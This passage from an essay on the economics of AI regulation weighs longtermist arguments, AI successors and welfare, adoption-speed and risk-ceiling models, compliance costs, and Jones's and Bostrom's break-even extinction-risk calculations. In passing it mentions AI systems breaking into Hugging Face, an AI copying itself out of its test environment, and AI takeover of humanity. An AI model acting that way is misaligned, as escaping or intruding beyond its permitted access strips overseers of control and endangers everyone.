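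Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that such corrections don't reduce the stakes nearly enough. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the risk will fall almost to zero for a billion years, or ten million centuries. Removing a 20 percent risk now is then worth at least 20,000 centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism* similarly cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to call survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. This is a good reply, because although Thorstad's argument greatly reduces the expected value of safety, that value stays large unless we are nearly certain that the danger will never pass.

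### Tiny probabilities and unknown effects

Arguments that rely on small chances of huge payoffs can justify almost anything. If 10³⁸ lives are at stake, a chance of one in 10²⁵ of saving them is worth ten trillion lives, over a thousand times as many as there are people alive today. Someone who claimed to offer that chance could demand any sacrifice. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Two ways to avoid it are to accept that value has a maximum and to ignore chances below some threshold.

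Fanaticism is a good reason to distrust calculations about filling galaxies with minds, but a much weaker reason to ignore the risk of extinction, since a one percent risk isn't tiny and a million years on Earth is long enough to make it matter. But *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the leading arguments for risk from AI fail, the case for prioritizing the distant future weakens, and problems such as poverty and climate change become relatively more important.

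Our ignorance of long-run effects is harder to deal with, because small changes in policy can have large effects in opposite directions and nobody can work out the net effect. A ten-year delay, for example, might give democracies time to write good rules, or it might let a dictatorship catch up and shape the world for centuries. MacAskill adds that a world which only just avoids a catastrophe is probably badly governed, so the future we save may be worse than average.

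Confidence about the year 3000 is hard to justify. Extinction is the main exception, because people can't recover from it. The rules for the first very powerful AI systems might be another, if those systems could keep a government or constitution in place indefinitely. An argument about AI is much more reliable if it also holds for the next hundred years.

### AI successors

An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to build a civilisation. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that an AI takeover is different, because AI systems could kill or permanently disempower humanity and then build a flourishing civilisation themselves. A utilitarian who cares impartially about welfare has no reason to prefer human welfare to machine welfare. So Barnett thinks Bostrom's argument doesn't straightforwardly support delaying AI, and that people who use it often rely on an unstated preference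 for the human species.

Barnett agrees that a takeover would be terrible for the people it killed. But if those deaths are the only reason to delay AI, they have to be weighed against the deaths of people waiting for better medicine. By that comparison, the ten-year delay in the earlier example is a mistake.

Critics reply that AI systems may not be conscious, in which case their civilisation could contain no welfare. They also argue that our descendants would share many of our values through upbringing, culture and biology, while AI systems might pursue goals we would consider worthless. Barnett answers that people train AI systems on human data, and that an AI civilisation could as easily turn out better than ours as worse. Since nobody knows which would happen, he would suspend judgment.

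Suspending judgment about the value of AI successors doesn't remove the long-run stakes. In the example, the delay gives future people 100 trillion years of life in expectation. If the successors' civilisation would be 90 percent as valuable as a human one, preventing a takeover still preserves a tenth of that, or 10 trillion years, far more than people now alive lose from the delay. The delay would be a mistake only if the successors were more than 99.99 percent as valuable as our descendants. Barnett therefore needs a positive reason to expect that they would be at least about as good as us. But his critics can't simply assume that a world without people would be worth nothing.

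People who care about the distant future are also divided over whether humans should stay in charge. Moorhouse contrasts a "humanity forever" view with a "worthy successor" view, in which the best futures may have very different inhabitants and values. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, found speakers who expect AI to carry life from Earth into space. They might accept humanity's gradual disempowerment, provided the successors were worthy. Someone who wants humans to stay in charge could see the same peaceful transition as the loss of everything that mattered.

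### The welfare of AI systems

Even if people stay in charge, AI systems might have welfare of their own, and they could far outnumber us. Suppose advanced AI raises the welfare of ten billion people by one unit each, and there are a trillion AI systems. If the systems are conscious and each has a life worth 0.1 units, the total gain rises from 10 billion units to 110 billion. If each life is instead worth −0.02 units, slightly worse than nothing, the systems lose 20 billion units and the net effect is a loss of 10 billion. If, in that second case, there is only a 10 percent chance that the systems are conscious, their expected loss is 2 billion units and the expected net effect is a gain of 8 billion.

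Farming shows that such a reversal is possible. According to Forethought, factory farms didn't exist in 1900, but by 2025 they were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the suffering caused by animal farming may cancel most or all of the growth in human welfare. GDP includes the value of the meat but not the animals' suffering, and it would also omit any suffering of AI systems.

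On person-affecting views, good lives for AI systems add nothing to the gain, because those systems wouldn't exist if we didn't build them. Many people who accept this still think it wrong to create a being whose life is miserable. On their view, the welfare of AI systems can reduce the net benefit of AI but can't increase it.

It isn't obvious what treating conscious AI systems well would involve. If people own these systems as they now own software, they might make the systems suffer, or give them much worse lives than they could have had. Ownership might be wrong even if the systems enjoyed their work, and shutting one down might be a kind of death. But if AI systems had full voting rights and multiplied quickly, they could soon outvote humans.

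Treating AI systems decently might be cheap. If so, a minority who cared about them could pay everyone else to treat them well, even if most people were indifferent. But someone would first have to recognise that the systems were being treated badly. Oppressed people have often won better treatment by protesting and going on strike. Chickens can't do either, and although AI systems perhaps could, developers could train them never to complain. Regulators would therefore need better evidence than the systems' own reports.

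## What regulation costs and what it adds

Rules against mistreating AI systems could increase the net benefit of AI, but most of the debate about regulation is over the benefits it takes away. Suppose a government requires every AI system that gives medical advice to pass a year of tests. Fewer patients get dangerous advice, but all patients wait a year for good advice. Some useful systems never appear because their developers expect them to fail the tests or lose money. Large companies can more easily pay for testers and lawyers, so the rule may protect firms already in the market. But doctors who refused to use an untested system may start using one that has passed.

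That last effect, trust, is the hardest to estimate. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that people pay what an AI product is worth to them minus the harm they expect it to do them. Someone who values a product at $20 a month and expects $15 of harm will pay only $5, and a test that convinced them it was harmless would raise this to $20. In the New York Fed's survey, more than a third of firms not using AI worried about accuracy. A trusted test might persuade some of them to use it, but the survey doesn't show how many.

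### When slow adoption is best

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be disastrous. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may have a hidden flaw, which would become apparent at a random date. The damage would then grow with the technology's power, and some sectors would be unable to switch back. For instance, schools that relied on chatbots might be unable to give them up after finding that they harm learning.

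Waiting helps because every quiet year makes the flaw less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the probability of a flaw starts at 20 percent, and a flaw takes 20 years to appear on average. After 20 years without a disaster the probability is about 8 percent, and after 40 years about 3 percent. A sector should switch when

extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

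so the sectors where a disaster would do least damage go first. The example assumes that damage is one to five times a sector's output, that half the sectors using the technology would be stuck, and that the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60.

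It makes sense to adopt a better technology more slowly because the damage grows along with the technology. At the paper's discount rate of 4 percent, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of 71 times its first year's amount, and one that grows by 3.8 percent, 500 times. The benefits grow too, but a sector that waits misses only some years of them, while the damage is permanent in a sector stuck with a flawed technology.

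The exact number of decades isn't reliable. Acemoglu and Lensman assume the two technologies start at equal quality, so early adopters gain almost nothing. If the new one started twice as good, then with slower improvement, the same formula implies that about a quarter of sectors would switch at once and the rest within 23 years. With faster improvement, full adoption would still take about 55 years. The model also works only if the technology improves more slowly than the discount rate, so it doesn't apply to the double-digit growth that some people expect from AI.

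Other assumptions could reverse the conclusion. In the model, people learn about the flaw equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they instead learn mainly by using it, some early adoption is worthwhile. If the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt faster. Acemoglu and Lensman also point out that faster adoption can be best if rules prevent misuse directly. Good safety rules can therefore partly replace delay.

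Unregulated companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media platform could profit from AI-made disinformation even if it were disastrous for democracy, and the platform would then be among the first to use it. A single tax on all AI use would slow everyone down without changing the order. A temporary ban in only the most dangerous sectors can change the order, and the paper proves that some ban of this kind is better than no regulation.

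### Testing on a few people first

In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, people learn about a product by trying it on a small group. An invented example shows why this is useful. One million people would each get $10 of value from an AI product, but there is a 20 percent chance that it does $80 of harm to the public for each user. Releasing it to everyone brings $10 million of benefits and $16 million of expected harm, so a regulator who had to decide today should ban it. A test on 10,000 people has an expected loss of only $60,000. If the test reliably shows whether the product is harmful, the regulator can release it in the 80 percent of cases where it is safe, for an expected benefit of $8 million. When the expected harm is small enough, immediate release is better than waiting for a test.

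Making the developer pay for any harm fails if the developer is more optimistic than the public or can't pay in full. A developer who puts the chance of harm at 5 percent expects to pay $4 million and releases the product at once. A developer who accepts the 20 percent figure but has only $10 million to lose expects to pay just $2 million. A tax charged in advance could correct for optimism, but the regulator would need to know what the developer really believes, and developers would exaggerate their worries to pay less. Guerreiro and his co-authors therefore want the regulator to set the size of the test, then approve or withdraw the product. The compulsory insurance that Bengio wants would help somewhat with both the developer's optimism and its inability to pay, since an insurer would judge the risk and have money to cover the harm.

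The result depends on being able to undo the test. The model assumes that withdrawing a product ends the harm, which is roughly true of a bad tutoring app but not of an AI system that has copied itself out of its test environment. A small test can also miss harms that take years or millions of users to appear, such as political polarisation. The paper warns that dominant firms may shape the rules in their own interest.

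### Speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both by waiting and by doing. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a developer may scale up its technology in each period, and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap by working out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and developers may go slower than the cap allows.

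The argument for this cap assumes that developers are more willing to take risks than society is, because they keep more of the gains or suffer less of the harm. A developer that stays below the limit has probably learned something that would worry everyone else even more. If it has learned nothing bad, it goes as fast as the limit allows, which is what the regulator wanted. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy does better in the worst case, whatever developers know and however much they like risk. Of the policies that do equally well in the worst case, the cap is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

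The proof doesn't cover a developer that keeps little of the benefit but pays for most of the harm, for instance through lawsuits. Such a developer would go too slowly, and a cap can't speed it up. The proof gives the form of the limit, but Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. In June 2026 they thought policy action was perhaps still some distance away, since powerful AI had done no significant harm. The next month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

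Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a leading AI company that needs 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. The regulator caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and promises to delay each stage by no more than a year. To stay within both limits, the company first does only safety research and then follows its original development plan. Its computing power quadruples every year, so after a year's wait it can follow that plan with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research.

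If safety research is just productive enough for this to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose all the value of the company's services over the first two years but only 13 percent over five, because most of the five-year value comes late. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes in his main case, seven and a half months of it are enough and customers lose about 4 percent. If it is less than 57 percent as productive as that, no policy can keep both promises. Nobody has measured this productivity, and Gan takes his inputs from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His figures therefore show that the losses from a pause could be small, but don't establish that they would be.

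### What fast adoption costs workers

Fast adoption can harm workers even if nothing goes wrong with the technology. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares two transitions that automate the same 35 percent of work. Adoption goes from 10 to 90 percent of its final level in 14.6 years on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast one. Workers who lose their jobs need retraining, but teachers and training places are scarce. In the main case, retraining can move at most 2.6 percent of the workforce into new jobs each year, just enough for the peak of the slow transition. On the fast path, job losses peak at nearly 9 percent of the workforce a year, so workers wait longer for new jobs, and wages fall in the jobs they are moving to. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 percent on the slow path to 26 percent on the fast one, a difference of almost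 6 percent of the whole workforce.

In return, the economy gets AI's productivity gain sooner. That gain must reach at least 7.2 percent at full adoption to offset the cost of the faster transition, or 12 percent if only market output counts. The 7.2 percent figure values time outside work at 58 percent of the earnings people give up.

| Assumption | Productivity gain needed to break even |
|---|---|
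| Main case | 7.2% |
| Twice the retraining capacity | 3.4% |
| Half the retraining capacity | 9.0% |
| AI automates 25% of work | 3.8% |
| AI automates 45% of work | 9.9% |
| Time outside work is worth 30% of lost earnings | 9.5% |

The paper compares the 7.2 percent with two OECD estimates of AI's effect over ten years, 4.1 and 9.4 percent. Only the higher estimate would justify the rush. Acemoglu's formula with updated inputs gives 6 to 12 percent, which is mostly above 7.2. But Levy Yeyati counts a dollar lost by a displaced worker the same as a dollar gained by anyone else. If an extra dollar is worth less to people who have more, the gain needed to justify the rush would be larger, unless the winners compensated the losers.

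Employers have too little reason to spread job losses out, because they pay none of the cost that each displaced worker imposes on others. At the peak of the slow transition, each extra displaced worker lengthens the wait for others, which costs them 1.29 years of average earnings. Five years later, the cost is 0.46 years. Slowing adoption is one remedy, but the table suggests that a government could do much of the same good by doubling the number of training places, without delaying the technology.

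### The cost of obeying the rules

Estimates of compliance costs depend a good deal on who makes them. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate by Moritz Laurer and colleagues that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of the cost of an AI system. That maximum applies to high-risk systems whose developers would otherwise do none of what the law requires. Laurer had worked on the European Commission's impact study. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives a maximum of €400,000 for some systems.

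Economists commissioned by California estimated that a business would need 120 hours, at a cost of about $6,800, for its first risk assessment under the state's new privacy rules. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that such official figures are too low. He asked three chatbots to play compliance officers, and two estimated 400 to 580 hours. A chatbot's guess is poor evidence of what businesses will spend, and Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic". His point about scale is more convincing, because more than 52,000 businesses might have to do risk assessments. Even at the official estimate, the assessments would cost them $354 million in the first year.

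Rules for the few companies that build the most advanced models are far cheaper. A reporting rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed would have taken 5,000 hours a year, shared between at most 15 companies. Industry groups objected that the burden would be much heavier, but even ten times as many hours, at $100 each, would cost only $5 million a year, which is trivial for companies that spend billions on computing. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, adds that the economic gains will come mainly from using AI rather than developing it, so rules for developers need not hold back growth much. That argument is good for paperwork but weaker for delay, because delaying a better model also delays everything people would have built with it.

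### What a year's delay forgoes

The Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, counts two kinds of hidden loss: the output that rules prevent now, and the products that never appear because of them. Furman's examples in *Regulating AI* include deaths from cancer and car crashes that faster progress would have prevented. Hardly anyone has tried to add up these losses. Charlie_Guthmann (2026) wrote in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* that they had not seen a great analysis of the question.

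If AI will permanently raise incomes, a year's delay costs one year of the increase. That is about five weeks' income for a 10 percent rise and nine years' income for a tenfold rise, though the larger sum would go to people who were already rich by today's standards. In the welfare formula, a year at ten times today's consumption is worth 15 to 38 percent more than a year at today's, so an average American who misses one loses as much welfare as in two to five months of life. If AI medicine would also give everyone 20 more years, a year's delay would lose 1.2 billion years of life, or nearly two months for every person alive. As a rough upper estimate, the average person would lose the equivalent of four to six months of life if all these gains came a year later.

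Delaying everything would require a large sacrifice from people, but a pause in training new models would delay much less at first. Charlie_Guthmann imagines a pause during which people can still adapt existing models, write better software around them and reorganise companies to use them. They would have plenty to do, since adoption is still shallow.

Bayesian Investor's *financial costs of an ai pause* (2026) puts the loss from a two-year pause starting in 2028 much higher, at $112 trillion of AI revenue in present value. The estimate assumes that economic growth would otherwise climb to 30 percent a year by 2040, which the author describes as a guess at what markets will expect rather than a forecast. It also assumes that regulation holds progress to half speed after the pause. AI revenue in 2040 is $26 trillion with the pause and $201 trillion without it. If the pause only delayed everything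 by two years, revenue in 2040 would be $101 trillion. More than two-fifths of that year's loss therefore comes from the slower progress after the pause, so a government that wanted to limit the cost would also need to plan carefully how the pause ends.

### Medicines and data protection

Drug approval is the best-studied case of rules that make people wait. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, the United States began to require proof that a new drug works, in addition to proof that it is safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. New drugs also became scarcer in Britain, which had not passed the same law, so the law probably caused only part of the fall. Thirty years later, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers with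 the money, and approvals became faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs saved well over 100,000 years of life, while patients lost at most about 56,000 to drugs that the agency later withdrew for safety reasons.

The second episode is encouraging for AI because it suggests that a regulator with enough staff can cut delay without lowering its standards. The EU's AI Office, with 40 people working on safety, doesn't yet have enough staff to do this. But weighing the lives lost to bad drugs against the lives lost to delay makes sense because an agency can withdraw a bad drug. The same approach doesn't work for AI systems that people could lose control of, because an agency might not be able to withdraw them.

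The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, shows that rules can reduce competition. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared as a result, and that launches of new apps fell by half. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent and that the market for those suppliers became 17 percent more concentrated, with Google gaining market share. These findings support Furman, who warns that regulation can protect established firms from competitors and that people should be suspicious when technology giants are enthusiastic about it.

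Those figures leave out the value of the privacy that Europeans gained, so they measure the law's cost rather than its net effect. They are also more relevant to rules for ordinary AI products than to rules for the largest models, which few small companies could afford to build anyway.

### A policy that raises the gain

Some rules can increase AI's net gain without making AI itself safer. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, add AI to DICE, a standard model of how the economy and the climate affect each other. Without AI, growth in income per person slows to 1.8 percent a year by 2100. In their modest case, AI resembles earlier information technology and keeps growth at about 2.1 percent. In their large case, AI resembles an industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1 percent. By the paper's figures, these gains are worth as much as permanent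 increases in consumption of roughly 8 and 87 percent, before subtracting the damage from the extra warming.

AI raises emissions because data centres use a lot of energy and because a richer economy produces more of everything. It also helps people save energy and prepare for floods and storms, but in the model these benefits aren't nearly enough to cancel the damage.

| | Modest AI | Large AI |
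|---|---|---|
| Extra warming by 2100 under current weak climate policy | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's gain lost under current policy | about a fifth | about a quarter |
| Share lost with a 2°C limit on warming | 10.6% | 3.0% |
| Share lost with the best carbon tax | 3.6% | 1.1% |

In the model, climate policy, including a carbon tax, encourages investment in AI because less climate damage means higher returns later. With a 2°C limit and large AI, the best rate of investment in AI in 2100 is 12.7 percent of output, compared with 5.1 percent under current policy. The limit preserves less of the gain than the tax does because meeting it requires spending more on cutting emissions than the avoided damage is worth in this model.

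Within both the modest-AI and large-AI cases, the model's results depend more on how much damage warming does, which economists disagree about, than on AI's own emissions or its help in coping with the climate. Whether AI will be modest or large is a deeper uncertainty. The model assumes that the whole world adopts the tax. It treats current policy as equivalent to a worldwide carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020, rising by 2.5 percent a year. The best tax with modest AI is $105 a tonne in 2050.

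## How much remaining risk the gains can justify

Climate damage would offset part of AI's benefits, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would also destroy everything people would have had without AI. How much risk of extinction is worth taking depends on how much AI would improve life if things go well.

Suppose a person's remaining life is worth V₀ without AI, V₁ if AI goes well, and nothing if everyone dies. Let δ be the remaining risk, meaning the probability of catastrophe that is left after regulation. AI is then better than never having it when

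(1 − δ) × V₁ > V₀, or δ < 1 − V₀/V₁

The limit on δ is the break-even risk, at which the expected gain falls to zero. If AI made life worth 25 percent more, the break-even risk would be 20 percent, because an 80 percent chance of 1.25 is worth 1.

The table gives the break-even risk for an average American whose income rises immediately and stays higher. It uses the welfare formula in which γ determines how quickly extra consumption loses value.

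| Lasting rise in income | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (Anthropic's modest scenario) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 8.3% (substantial scenario) | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| 32.4% (extreme scenario) | 4.5% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Infinite | 100% | 14% | 7.7% |

For small gains, γ hardly matters. A year of life is worth about six years of consumption, so a 1 percent rise in income justifies a risk of about a sixth of 1 percent. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent gain, if it all became income, would justify a risk of about 0.1 percent. For enormous gains, γ matters more than the size of the gain. With γ = 2, the break-even risk is 13 percent if income grows tenfold and only 14 percent if it grows without limit.

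Smaller gains require stricter regulation. If AI carried a 5 percent risk without any rules, regulation would have to remove about 20 percent of that risk for AI to break even in the extreme scenario, and about 95 percent in the modest one. AI with modest effects is probably less dangerous. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones points out that the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to threaten humanity's existence. But the link is weak, because a model that helped someone design a pandemic could be very dangerous before it had raised incomes much.

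Breaking even is a low standard, because people would then gain nothing on average from AI. In the extreme scenario, welfare rises by 4.1 percent if nothing goes wrong, and each percentage point of risk reduces that gain by about a quarter. A rule that cost a tenth of the extra income would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by just 0.3 percentage points. A government that had already brought the risk below the break-even level would therefore still have good reason to reduce it further.

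### Rapid growth with a yearly risk

In his simplest model, Jones supposes that a society can run an AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a small chance of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors' consumption then stays constant. One more year of use is worthwhile as long as

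value of a year of life < growth per year / risk per year

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. That value is about 6 today, and it rises as people get richer. If the AI carries a risk of 1 percent a year, the right-hand side is 10, so the society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
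|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the AI carries a risk of 2 percent a year, the right-hand side is 5, which is below 6, so the society should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is. With γ = 1, doubling the yearly risk changes the best policy from accepting a one in three chance of extinction to having no AI at all. The table shows how much the best policy depends on numbers that nobody knows, but it is not a basis for choosing a policy, because Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

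The model also implies that poorer people should accept more risk from AI than richer people. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years' consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American, and 13 years' consumption to someone who consumes twice the average. The poorer person should accept 10 percent growth at a yearly risk of up to 4 percent, and the richer person only up to about 0.8 percent. By this reasoning, the people who run AI companies should be among the most cautious, unless they expect to gain much more than everyone else.

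### Longer lives

Jones also has a more realistic model, in which the risk of extinction comes only once, when people switch on the AI. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI, and with AI it either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately. Each person has a 1 percent chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and AI may halve that chance. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking.

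| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite income | Infinite income, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2, infinite income justifies a risk of only 7 percent here, compared with 14 percent in the earlier table. The earlier table assumed that income would stay constant without AI, whereas here ordinary growth would provide half of the welfare gain anyway.

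Lower mortality justifies far more risk than higher income does, because extra years of life directly offset the years that people might lose to extinction. Even if incomes stayed constant, halving mortality would justify a 25 percent risk of extinction. That figure assumes that medicine would never improve without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve mortality fifty years later anyway, the justified risk falls to 16 percent.

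Caring more about the future can either lower or raise the justified risk. Suppose γ is 2, AI brings infinite income, and the discount rate is much lower than in the table. If mortality stays the same, the justified risk falls from 7 to 3 percent, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If mortality halves, the justified risk rises from 30 to 91 percent. This is because the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever, and at a very low discount rate this growth outweighs almost everything else. Jones also considers a world with a fixed number of births each year. Doubling life expectancy then eventually doubles the population, which justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

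Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gets even higher figures by assuming that superintelligence could raise people's average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, which is how long they would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If superintelligence would either kill everyone immediately or give them such long lives, it would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of death was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will die of something anyway.

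The 97 percent comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If people gain only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold is 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also becomes twice as good. Discounting at 3 percent a year lowers the threshold from 97 to about 44 percent.

Nobody knows whether anyone could live for 1,400 years, and the evidence that AI could even double lifespans is weak. But even a small chance of such a long life can largely determine the result. Suppose successful AI gives people a 10 percent chance of 1,400 more years and a 90 percent chance of 60. The average is 194 years, so the threshold is 79 percent. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent a year lowers the threshold to 19 percent.

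Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. In some versions of his model, he therefore values each extra year less than the one before, at a rate typical of health economics studies. But by itself, that rate implies that a person should accept a 40 percent risk of immediate death to double their remaining life. If most people would refuse that bet too, the formula still overstates their willingness to gamble.

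### AI now, later or never

The 97 percent threshold also applies only if people must choose between AI now and no AI ever. If they could have safer AI a little later, they should ask whether the extra safety is worth the wait.

Suppose that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and that 2.5 percent of people die each year while they wait, the constant death rate that gives people 40 more years on average. Waiting a year then improves each person's chance of living to enjoy the benefits of AI only if today's risk is above about 20 percent. If the risk is 50 percent today and AI starts now, that chance is 50 percent. If AI starts next year, the risk is 45 percent, so each person has a 97.5 percent chance of living until the launch and a 55 percent chance of surviving it, or about 54 percent overall. If the risk is only 10 percent today, the chance of enjoying the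 benefits is 90 percent with AI now and about 89 percent with AI next year.

A death rate of 2.5 percent, which Bostrom also uses, is too high for a short delay. Only about 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year. Most people now alive will die decades from now, when they are old, so a constant rate overstates how many of them would die during a short delay. At the actual death rate, AI now is better than AI next year only if the risk is below about 7 percent.

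Counting future people lowers the acceptable risk further. If they matter as much as people alive today, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose that chance is 0.1 percent a year and AI would remove it. Building AI now is then better than waiting only if the risk from AI itself is below about 1 percent.

| Alternative to AI now | Loss from a year's wait | AI now is better if its risk is below |
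|---|---|---|
| No AI ever | – | 97% |
| AI next year, constant death rate | 2.5% | about 20% |
| AI next year, actual death rate | 0.8% | about 7% |
| AI next year, counting future people | 0.1% | about 1% |

The 97 percent figure is therefore a poor guide for anyone who can still make AI safer by waiting. It would be relevant only if every delay became permanent or safety research achieved nothing.

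Bostrom's paper goes well beyond the choice between now and never. In his basic timing model, launching immediately is best only if the risk is below

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AI, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes 1 percent of the risk each year, this threshold is 69 percent. If it removes 10 percent, the threshold is 19 percent, and if it removes half, it is 3 percent. Faster safety progress lowers the risk worth taking because each year of waiting achieves more.

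The table gives the delays Bostrom calculates to be best if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year. Each column keeps the assumptions of the columns to its left.

| Risk today | Every year counts equally | 3% discount rate | Life after AI is twice as good | Extra years lose value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
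| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting makes the best delay longer because it reduces the value of distant centuries much more than the value of the next few decades, which people could lose in a catastrophe. If life after AI is better, the best delay is shorter because people lose more by waiting. The best delay is also short when safety progress is very slow or very fast. If the risk is 50 percent and every year counts equally, the best delay is zero when safety work removes 1 percent of the risk each year, 9.4 years when it removes 10 percent, and 3.9 years when it removes half.

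Safety progress probably won't be steady. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after developers have built a very powerful system, when they can study the system itself instead of guessing what it will be like. In one of his scenarios, safety work then reduces the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and 5 percent a year for five years after that. He calculates that if the risk in this scenario is 20 percent when developers finish the system, they should wait 1.3 years before releasing it. In some scenarios, he finds that they should also speed up earlier development to reach this stage sooner.

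Companies could easily follow the advice to build quickly and ignore the advice to pause before release. They already race to build powerful systems, and pausing just before release would mean holding back a product when it is most valuable. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months ahead of their rivals, so no company could pause alone for 1.3 years without losing its lead. A late pause would need an agreement or a law, which governments would have to prepare before the system existed.

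Testing can improve on any fixed delay, but only if developers act on the results. Bostrom adds a rather weak test to his model, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. In one scenario, testing moves the average launch from 1.5 to 3 years after developers finish the system and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent. In another, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because developers learn that some systems are safer than they feared.

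Several readers objected that weaker AI or ordinary medicine might slow ageing first, and that people who already expected to live for centuries could wait longer for superintelligence. Bostrom models this case. In one scenario where the risk is 50 percent when developers finish the system, the best pause is 1.3 years at today's death rates and 6.3 years if medicine has already made deaths as rare as superintelligence would. Lowering the discount rate from 3 percent to 1.5 percent extends the second pause to nearly 15 years. This gives governments a reason to fund research on ageing even if they intend to build superintelligence eventually.

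### Whose lives and whose decision

All of Bostrom's results assume a person-affecting view. Replying to readers online, he said he wouldn't defend this as the correct view, though it might be one component of a better one. Many critics think his version is too narrow even for people now alive, because it counts only the length and quality of their lives. Most people also want their children to grow up and humanity to survive. Bostrom replies that love within families can favor either caution or speed, since people who want more time for their grandchildren may also want an earlier cure for their parents.

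Even a small concern for later generations makes the best launch date much later. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 to 1,008 years, but the risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

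In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He suspects most people would think it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a chance to live to 1,000. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also worries that policymakers will treat Bostrom's figures as advice despite the caveats.

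The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A patient who agrees to an operation risks only their own life, whereas a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Bostrom answers that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That justifies doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone the right to act on the result. A majority that votes to wait also decides for others, including people who will die before the new medicine arrives. But waiting, unlike extinction, can usually be reversed. Bostrom fears, though, that a temporary ban could become permanent.

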